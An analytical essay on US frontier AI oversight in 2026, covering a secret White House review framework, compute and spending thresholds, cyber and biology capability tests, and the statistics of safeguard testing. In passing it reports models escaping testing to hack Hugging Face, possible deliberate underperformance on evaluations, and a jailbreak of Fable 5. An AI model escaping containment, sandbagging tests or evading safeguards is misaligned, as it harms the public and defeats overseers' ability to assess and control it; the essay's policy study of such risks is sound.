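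One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the Anthropic directive on 23 June. The small company, which makes litigation software, had lost access to Fable 5 with four large projects under way. Legion's founder, Rothrock (2026), states in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that the directive had no expiry date and gave customers no way to ask for their access back. The government withdrew the directive a week after the suit was filed, and Legion dropped the case before a judge decided whether the directive was lawful.

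Developers have more at stake than their customers but also more reason to keep quiet. PYMNTS reported that industry representatives had told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, did, however, say publicly that there was a "real need for a formal process". The process tends to stay informal because the companies best placed to challenge a decision, and so force officials to explain it, are afraid to.

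### The disadvantage to smaller developers

Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration showed the framework to a selected group of large companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Stan (2026) reported the same exclusion in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and complained that established companies can prepare for the rules while their challengers can't read them.

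On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. They included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold parts of it. But they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies capture the regulator and entrench their own models. They also wanted Congress to have the full text while it wrote legislation on the same subject.

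The complaint needs some qualification. Meta and Nvidia attended the August briefing, and Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models. A White House official also told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The dividing line therefore seems to be size more than openness. A small company whose models are far behind the frontier does not need to prepare for a review.

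The framework could help or hurt open-weight developers. Their exemption spares them a hurdle while they try to catch up. But Nolan found that some feared customers would prefer closed models that the government appeared to have approved. Developers also can't prepare for the possibility that officials will end the exemption.

Secrecy also harms companies that build on other developers' models. Rothrock has to decide whether to move some of Legion's few engineers onto backup systems, in case the government suspends another model without warning. Whether that would be a sensible precaution or a waste of money depends on what the framework contains. Legion's other developers are in Canada, so Rothrock also wants to know whether the framework allows restrictions by nationality, as the June directive did. Rothrock wrote the declaration to persuade a judge that the matter was urgent, but takes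 no position on how strict the rules should be and does not oppose careful review.

### The government's case for secrecy

Officials have said little publicly about why the framework should stay secret. The reasons Mitchell heard were that secrecy protects national security and that the document is still changing. There are three stronger arguments for secrecy.

The best-known argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model against a published test. A developer would want a low score, because a model below the threshold escapes review. This differs from the usual worry that a model will score too well because it has already seen the questions. A developer with the test items could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Publishing the jailbreaks used to test safeguards would cause a similar problem, because the developer could block each one and leave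 close variants working.

Publication could also reveal what the state can detect. A benchmark built with the NSA's help may include attack techniques or software flaws that the agency knows about and its adversaries don't. Even the choice of tasks could show a foreign intelligence service which attacks American defenders are looking for and which they have overlooked.

Supporters of flexibility argue that officials know too little to write lasting rules. A threshold that separates dangerous models from ordinary ones in August may catch nearly every new model by the following spring. Once officials publish a rule, companies plan around it and lobby against changes, which makes it harder to correct than an unpublished framework.

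Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for disclosure of the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority behind it, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government made its formal case in court papers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

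In its letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records, a total of 60 pages, seven of which are the framework itself. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and on exemptions for commercial secrets, internal deliberation and legal advice. The withheld records include the one the government cited for its legal authority, a draft of the executive order from May. Bot Mutiny, writing on 6 November, had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

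### What could be published

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Mitchell, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The arguments for secrecy mostly support this distinction, since they are strong for test items and for results that describe an unpatched flaw or a working attack, but weak for deadlines, eligibility rules and broad categories of capability. Knowing that reviewers look for models that can break into networks unaided, for example, doesn't help anyone pass or evade a test. De Mooy points out that export-control rules already combine public thresholds with classified methods of assessment.

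The concern that developers will train their models to beat the test is an especially poor reason to hide the framework from the public. Only developers can do this, and the largest ones have already read the framework. If it contained test items, officials would have already given them to the companies most able to exploit them.

Flexibility is a better argument for secrecy, but it supports provisional rules more than secret ones. The government could publish a dated version of the rules, warn that they will change, and replace them as the technology advances. Companies would lobby over the changes, but they can already do that now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before anyone else could.

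The official position has also shifted. In August, a White House official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. In October, the government withheld it partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects only properly classified material. Officials may have classified the document in the meantime, or the White House official may have been imprecise. The government also claimed in its letter that no part of any record could be separated out and released. That is hard to believe of the entire seven-page framework, since the order had already made public much of what the framework would cover.

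Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, argues that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". His argument is strong against the exemption for internal deliberation, which is meant for advice given before a decision, but not against the national security claim, which can also apply to final decisions.

Publishing the framework would resolve some of the critics' complaints but not others:

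| Missing rule | What could be public | What may need secrecy | Would publishing the framework resolve the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Categories of capability; how to ask for a ruling | Test items; perhaps the exact threshold | In part, since key terms were reportedly unclear even at the briefing |
| What a model must show | Conditions for release; the outcome of each review | Results that describe attacks or unpatched flaws | Only if the framework has a release standard |
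| When the clock starts and stops | Start, extensions and default outcome | Little or nothing | Only if officials have settled these points |
| Who becomes a trusted partner | Eligibility rules; how to apply | Some partners' names | Yes, if written criteria exist |
| How to contest a decision | Who hears an appeal, and on what grounds | Evidence from intelligence sources | No, unless the framework provides for an appeal |

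The exact threshold and the partners' names are difficult cases. Publishing the threshold alone would add hardly any clarity, because a score on a secret test means little to a developer who can't take the test. The government says it withholds partners' names to protect customer confidentiality, but security may be a better reason, since a list of the organisations holding a model with strong hacking skills would help anyone who wanted to steal it. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners.

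The smaller developers' complaint is most clearly about secrecy alone, because publishing the framework would give every company the same text at once. Cato's complaint about unequal treatment would remain until the government also explained individual decisions. Ball's complaint would also remain if the framework has no release standard, although developers would at least know they were waiting for officials to write one.

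## Can a developer know in advance that its model will be reviewed?

A developer commits money to a training run months before it has a finished model to test. Whether it can plan for a review depends on what triggers one. Laws and proposals use three measures: the computation used in training, the company's size or spending, and the finished model's abilities. A developer can work out the computation before training starts and find its size and spending in its own accounts, but it learns the model's abilities only once the model exists. The first two measures are stand-ins for those abilities, which are what reviewers care about.

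### Training compute

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out during training. The usual thresholds are 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26, ten times as many. De Mooy explains that these thresholds are attractive partly because compute is measurable and tied to expensive hardware. A developer can get a good estimate before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

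Outsiders find it harder to check a model's training compute. Developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator has to rely on company records and everyone else has to guess. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOPs. Such guesses may be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

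The figure of 10^26 was always a rough proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research has found models above this line to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, wanted the threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that taught it to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell short of 10^26 but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Both models also did better when they used more computation to reason about a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

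Lawmakers also have to decide which training operations count toward a compute threshold. When they first proposed these thresholds, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, observers estimated that later stages took 10 to 20%. California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto, counts the original training run as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

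That leaves room for dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the computing lost when a run fails and restarts. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after deployment, and a new model that is cheap to train because it uses a design discovered by a covered model. If states answer differently, a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Developers would have a reason to choose a counting method that keeps them just below the line, and regulators would have to audit training records to catch them, without making anyone safer.

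### A fixed line while algorithms improve

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed line gradually stops matching the danger it was meant to mark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and related each model's position to its training compute with a simple equation:

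C = k log F + b

C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Based on three families of Meta's Llama models, k is estimated at 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The requirement will fall below the lower of the two usual thresholds after about 15 months.

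The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the yearly gain ranged from a factor of 1 (no gain) to a factor of 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year. Earlier still, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, but it studied image recognition between 2012 and 2019. The table applies each rate to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

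| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in one year | In two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 53 months |
| 3-fold (earlier estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, upper end) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

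Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed line obsolete within a few years. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses the 16-month figure and still concludes that California's line will miss efficient new models while catching old, inefficient ones.

Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which is probably wrong. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, someone with a small budget gains less than the table suggests.

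Anthropic has since supplied direct evidence of the problem. IT之家 reported that McCandlish, in his December statement, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from McCandlish that these totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. California's broad way of counting would therefore not bring these models over the threshold.

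McCandlish's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. A commenter replying to backslashN noted that the disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26, so it doesn't prove that this threshold would have missed the models that alarmed Washington. But it means a leading developer can release several of the world's best models in a year without reaching the threshold in most American laws and bills.

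Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, but if training efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in only 15 months.

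Many lawmakers were preparing for the opposite problem, expecting cheaper computing to push ever more developers over the threshold. Orrick describes California's yearly review of its definitions as a guard against this kind of "scope creep". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office, her bill, the FRONTIER Act, lets a Commerce Department official increase the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Both problems can occur together, with ordinary models crossing the threshold as companies spend more while efficient and dangerous ones stay under it. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models, but it would also let more dangerous ones escape review.

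### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than particular models. Ball co-wrote the paper before entering the Trump administration and has since joined OpenAI. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company's finance department can tell whether the clause covers it, and a regulator can check the accounts without understanding how the company trains models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need less updating than a technical one, because the five to ten American firms at the frontier change more slowly than their products.

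They mainly argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Testing a model would reveal none of this. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine already on the market riskier.

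This is a good case for auditing large developers, but pre-deployment review also needs a way to choose which models to review. A company that knows it is covered still doesn't know whether the government will want to review its next minor update. Reviewing every release would be burdensome at the pace Chilson counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties may depend on a model's properties, as long as those properties don't determine whether the regime applies.

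California's SB 53 combines the two kinds of threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of its duties apply only when a model is trained with more than 10^26 operations and its developer has annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies and ordinary models, but a model that falls below either threshold is exempt from those duties. For example, they would not apply to a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however large Anthropic became.

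Revenue is also a worse measure than spending, since a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and still count as small. An obvious way to dodge either measure is to split a company into subsidiaries. California prevents this by adding up the revenue of affiliates, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for revenue and spending. A company could still try to book research costs under another heading.

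Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* says the New York legislature's bill covers developers that spend more than $100 million on compute. It also quotes a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that compute costs could flag too many models.

| Law or proposal | Numerical line | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (no longer in force) | 10^26 operations | De Mooy |
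| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | De Mooy |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and, after amendment, at least $100 million in training compute | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; "large" developers have revenue above $500 million | Orrick; Davis Polk |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Developer spends over $100 million on compute | Bloomberg Government |
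| Great American AI Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | De Mooy |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | Rep. Trahan's office |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months | Rep. Trahan's office |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, over 36 months | Rep. Trahan's office |
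| Anthropic's proposal since June 2026 | 10^25 operations, for large developers | IT之家 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Ball and Ramakrishnan |

A spending threshold would miss a small developer that built a dangerous model, and building one on a small budget becomes easier every year. Hardware gives about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms, this cuts the cost of reaching a fixed capability almost eightfold a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million in a year and $1.6 million in two. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, and Davidson's point about scale suggests that a small developer would do somewhat worse. But it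 could save most of the cost by starting from another developer's open-weight model.

A new dangerous ability will probably appear first at a large developer, because being first to develop one is expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public understand what the risks are. Watching the largest developers serves that purpose well and could give a year or more of warning before cheap imitations arrive, but it doesn't stop an imitator from releasing its model.

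The warning is more useful against some dangers than others. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws that a new model can exploit, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to an engineered virus in the same way. The poster backslashN raises a similar worry about proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. These agreements depend on unmonitored clusters staying harmless for long enough, which backslashN finds harder to believe after Anthropic's disclosure.

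### Measured capability

A capability trigger replaces these stand-ins with tests of what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers already name certain abilities in advance, such as helping people with only basic technical training to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Developers then test for these abilities, for instance by comparing how well novices carry out a simulated attack with and without the model. Such a trigger still works as algorithms improve, and it applies equally to models from small and large companies.

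It is also the hardest trigger to plan around. The developer can't run the test until the model exists, and can't run it at all if the test is secret, as under the June order. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure and may not yet be settled. The developer therefore learns close to the planned launch, when a delay costs the most, that its model is covered.

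Developers can forecast to some extent whether a model will be reviewed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, helps to predict how strong the model will be after pretraining. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and suggested that laboratories agree not to cross common limits, based partly on loss, until they could monitor their models well enough. He was proposing voluntary restraint, but a government could also use loss to trigger a review. Loss would be known earlier than a test result and, unlike a count of operations, would reflect improvements in algorithms. It would not be enough on its own, as Kaplan's article also shows, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning,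 the stage that gave o1 its advantage.

A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or not to record the ones they find, because finding one brings a review. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about the risks. Having the government run the test removes part of the problem, but the government would still need some reason to test that model.

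### Models that change, combine or stay inside the company

All three triggers work best for a finished model that one company releases once, but much of what developers now build doesn't fit that description.

Developers often keep training a model after they release it. California adds the new operations to the old total, which produces odd results near its threshold of 10^26 operations. A modest update of 3 × 10^24 operations would push a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 over the threshold, even if users barely noticed the difference. An update of the same size could give a model trained with 2 × 10^25 a dangerous skill and still leave it far below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act instead counts "substantial" modifications and gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for them. Criteria based on what the update changes would be more sensible than a running total, but somebody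 would have to test each update to apply them.

New tools can matter as much as new training. A developer can connect an old model to a web browser, a code editor and a set of passwords without changing the model itself. The product can then do things that the reviewers never examined, even though the model's compute total and original test score stay the same.

Developers also combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer with two models, a capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass review on its own but fail when combined with the other. De Mooy proposes assessing the whole system, including which models call on which others and what data they can access, and holding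 whoever assembles it accountable. The assembler could be a bank or a software company that has never trained a model and does not know that a frontier AI law might apply to it.

This problem is harder with open weights, because anyone can do the later training. The original developer can predict its own updates but not those of thousands of strangers, some of whom will deliberately remove the safeguards. A rule with a compute trigger must also specify who is responsible for the combined compute of the original and later training. If a small company downloads a model that took just over 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a day, it would be absurd to treat the company as a frontier developer. But if only the original developer is responsible, nobody has to report a modification that makes the model dangerous. A reviewer can account for some of these modifications by testing, before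 an open model's release, a version altered as a hostile user could alter it.

A review requirement triggered by release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for itself. Anthropic's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model from November. The June order's 30 days of access come before a planned release, so the period has no start date if the developer plans no release.

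A model can do damage before it is released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish attributes the law not covering the incident to its compute threshold. That may be right, although "reporting threshold" could equally refer to the harm an incident causes.

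The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A spending trigger is the easiest way to cover such models, because it applies to a company whether or not it releases anything.

### A public screen followed by a capability test

De Mooy proposes screening models with a public numerical threshold, like the limits on processor speed in export controls. A model that crossed the threshold would go to the government for a classified test, and only a model that did well enough on the test would become a covered model and face a full review.

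The screen could then be fairly crude. Lawmakers can set the line low because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it faces only a short test instead of weeks of waiting. They should not set it high, because models below the line are never tested. A line of 10^26 would have exempted most of the Claude models of 2026.

It would also help if a model had to meet only one of the screen's conditions. Most of SB 53's duties apply only when both the developer and the model are large. A screen could instead catch any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any major new model from a company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The first condition would catch a start-up's unusually large training run, and the second would catch a big laboratory's unusually efficient model. The screen would also cover internal models if the duty began when training ended rather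 than when the company announced a launch.

A small developer with an efficient model would still meet neither condition. Lowering the compute line to 10^24 operations would help for a while. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below that line in about 31 months. But the lower line would also cover many companies with no dangerous models, and some would have to hire lawyers to learn that they had nothing to worry about. De Mooy's design relies on other tools for what the screen misses, including incident reports, checks for important changes after training, and a power to update the criteria.

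A developer under this system would know before training whether its model had to be tested, and could schedule the test, but it would not know whether the model would go on to full review. Publishing the categories of ability that the test covers would let the developer make a reasonable guess from its own results. That would be enough for most models, which would be far below the threshold. A company training one of the strongest models in the world could assume that its model would go to full review.

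## Can the standard for release be stated in technical terms?

A trigger determines which models go to full review but doesn't set the standard for releasing them. Regulators could base that standard on what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how much danger it adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere (usually called marginal risk). A model can pass on one of these measures and fail on another.

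On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the top level in the company's safety policy. A standard based on capability alone would have blocked its release. OpenAI released the model two days later because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

In the June dispute over Fable 5, nobody had told Anthropic which test the model had to pass. It would have failed a strict safeguard test because of the jailbreak, but it would have passed a test of marginal risk if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

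### From a capability threshold to a test

A capability threshold starts as a description in words. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

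A hardened system is one with deliberately strengthened defences. The policy does not define how many systems are "many" or how new an attack has to be. To turn the description into a test, someone has to choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the threshold score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these choices for ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, the fix and ordinary developers' tools, but no example of an attack. It makes five attempts. A grader looks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. A model that can run any program in at least one attempt earns full marks for the flaw.

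Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of these results together. *Path to Astra* gives no score below which the model would not have been Critical, so a rival with slightly weaker results couldn't tell from the paper whether its own model was Critical.

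Whether a model meets a threshold can depend on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. In April, Mythos became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the British AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The institute reported that Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. That result meets a threshold of one success, but not one that requires success in at least half of attempts.

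The institute also uses a measure that fixes such choices in advance. It estimates the longest task that a model can complete with 80% reliability using up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length models could manage had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer could plan around a limit in this form, such as a ten-hour task at 80% reliability, if the regulator published examples of the tasks.

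The choice of tasks matters even more. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it solved none of the top-tier challenges when the security company Irregular tested it on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on the easy tier, 30% on medium, 39% on hard and zero on elite. The tier labels are also a poor guide to how often a model succeeds. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly with the supposed difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. A regulator who set the limit at "hard" would be relying on a ranking that doesn't match either model's results.

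Tests with planted flaws can make models look stronger than they are. The consultancy Booz Allen found that every model it tried scored near the maximum against a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero against a real, unknown flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

### The Zero Energy test network

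The AI Security Institute tried to avoid this weakness in Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has automated defences and no planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

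| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models solved the range the first time the institute used it, less than eight months after Mythos finished the previous one.

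The test gives an unusually clear result, since a model either takes over the network or doesn't, but that result depends on the set-up. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than planned, so although they had no login details, they started more like an intruder with a foothold. Other conditions made the task harder, because the models had no internet access and the small network offered fewer ways in than a real company's would.

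A law banning the release of any model that could complete Zero Energy would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol and blocked both Astra models. In fact, OpenAI released the first Astra model in September and the second a few days after the institute tested it in November. The rule would have been clear, but it would have ignored the safeguards on the version that the public uses. It would probably also have blocked nearly every leading model from then on. A capability that all new frontier models share is a reasonable trigger for closer examination, but using it as a release standard would effectively ban progress at the frontier.

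Regulators could replace the test with a harder one, but the institute can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so a developer can't use a score on the old test to predict one on the new test. OpenAI has also retired two tests that it had used for "High", the level below Critical, because recent models were getting nearly everything right. A statute would do better to name the ability and let an agency replace the tests, because a list of particular tests would soon be out of date.

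### When a model fails a capability test

Tests can show that a model has a capability more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because a model that fails a task may only have needed more time or better tools. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with a larger budget or different prompts, and it describes its results for the Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling". OpenAI also treats its results as a lower bound. Models may also behave differently if they suspect that they are being tested, or deliberately do worse. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly did worse on purpose.

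A standard that requires a model to be *unable* to do something must therefore specify how hard testers have to try and who has the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests of Astra could not "rule out" the Critical level. The company paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical.

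That is a sensible way to handle a model that testers haven't finished examining. As a legal standard, though, its results would be hard to predict, because a reviewer can nearly always think of another test that might have worked. It would be more usable if it fixed the amount of effort, so that a model passes if a team with a specified makeup, tools and budget can't get it to do the task.

### Biology

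Testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let a novice try to make and release a biological weapon with a model's help, so they test skills the novice would need. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company assumes that a main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed, and tests that skill with four sets of questions.

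For three of the sets, OpenAI's threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of human expert scores. For the tacit knowledge set, the threshold is the score obtained by answering each question with the experts' most common answer.

| Question set | Line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
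| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines to answer may still be able to answer correctly. Astra exceeds the threshold on the tacit knowledge set only because of this choice. Three of its four scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, but says that laboratory studies might change that classification.

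These numbers are precise, but how well they measure a model's ability to help someone make a weapon is a matter of opinion. A model might answer written questions better than most virologists and still be little use to someone who can't handle the equipment. The thresholds also depend on small groups of experts: 36 virologists for the first set, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the last.

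The Critical level for biology is even harder to define. OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI says the thresholds for the three newest tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It dropped an older test partly because the name of a software variable revealed how many of the options were correct. An official could easily check whether a model scored above 0.60 on the protein test, but biologists would have to judge whether a score of 0.60 is dangerous, and they may well disagree.

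### How many clean trials prove a safeguard?

Suppose testers make n attempts to get forbidden help from a model and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the safeguards fail less than 1% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would require about 470 trials.

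| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

It would take at least 300 trials to support Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocks the June jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Even the strictest claim in the table leaves room for harm on a popular service. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would let through 100 out of a million harmful requests.

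The same arithmetic applies to capability. Twelve successes in twelve runs of Zero Energy are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

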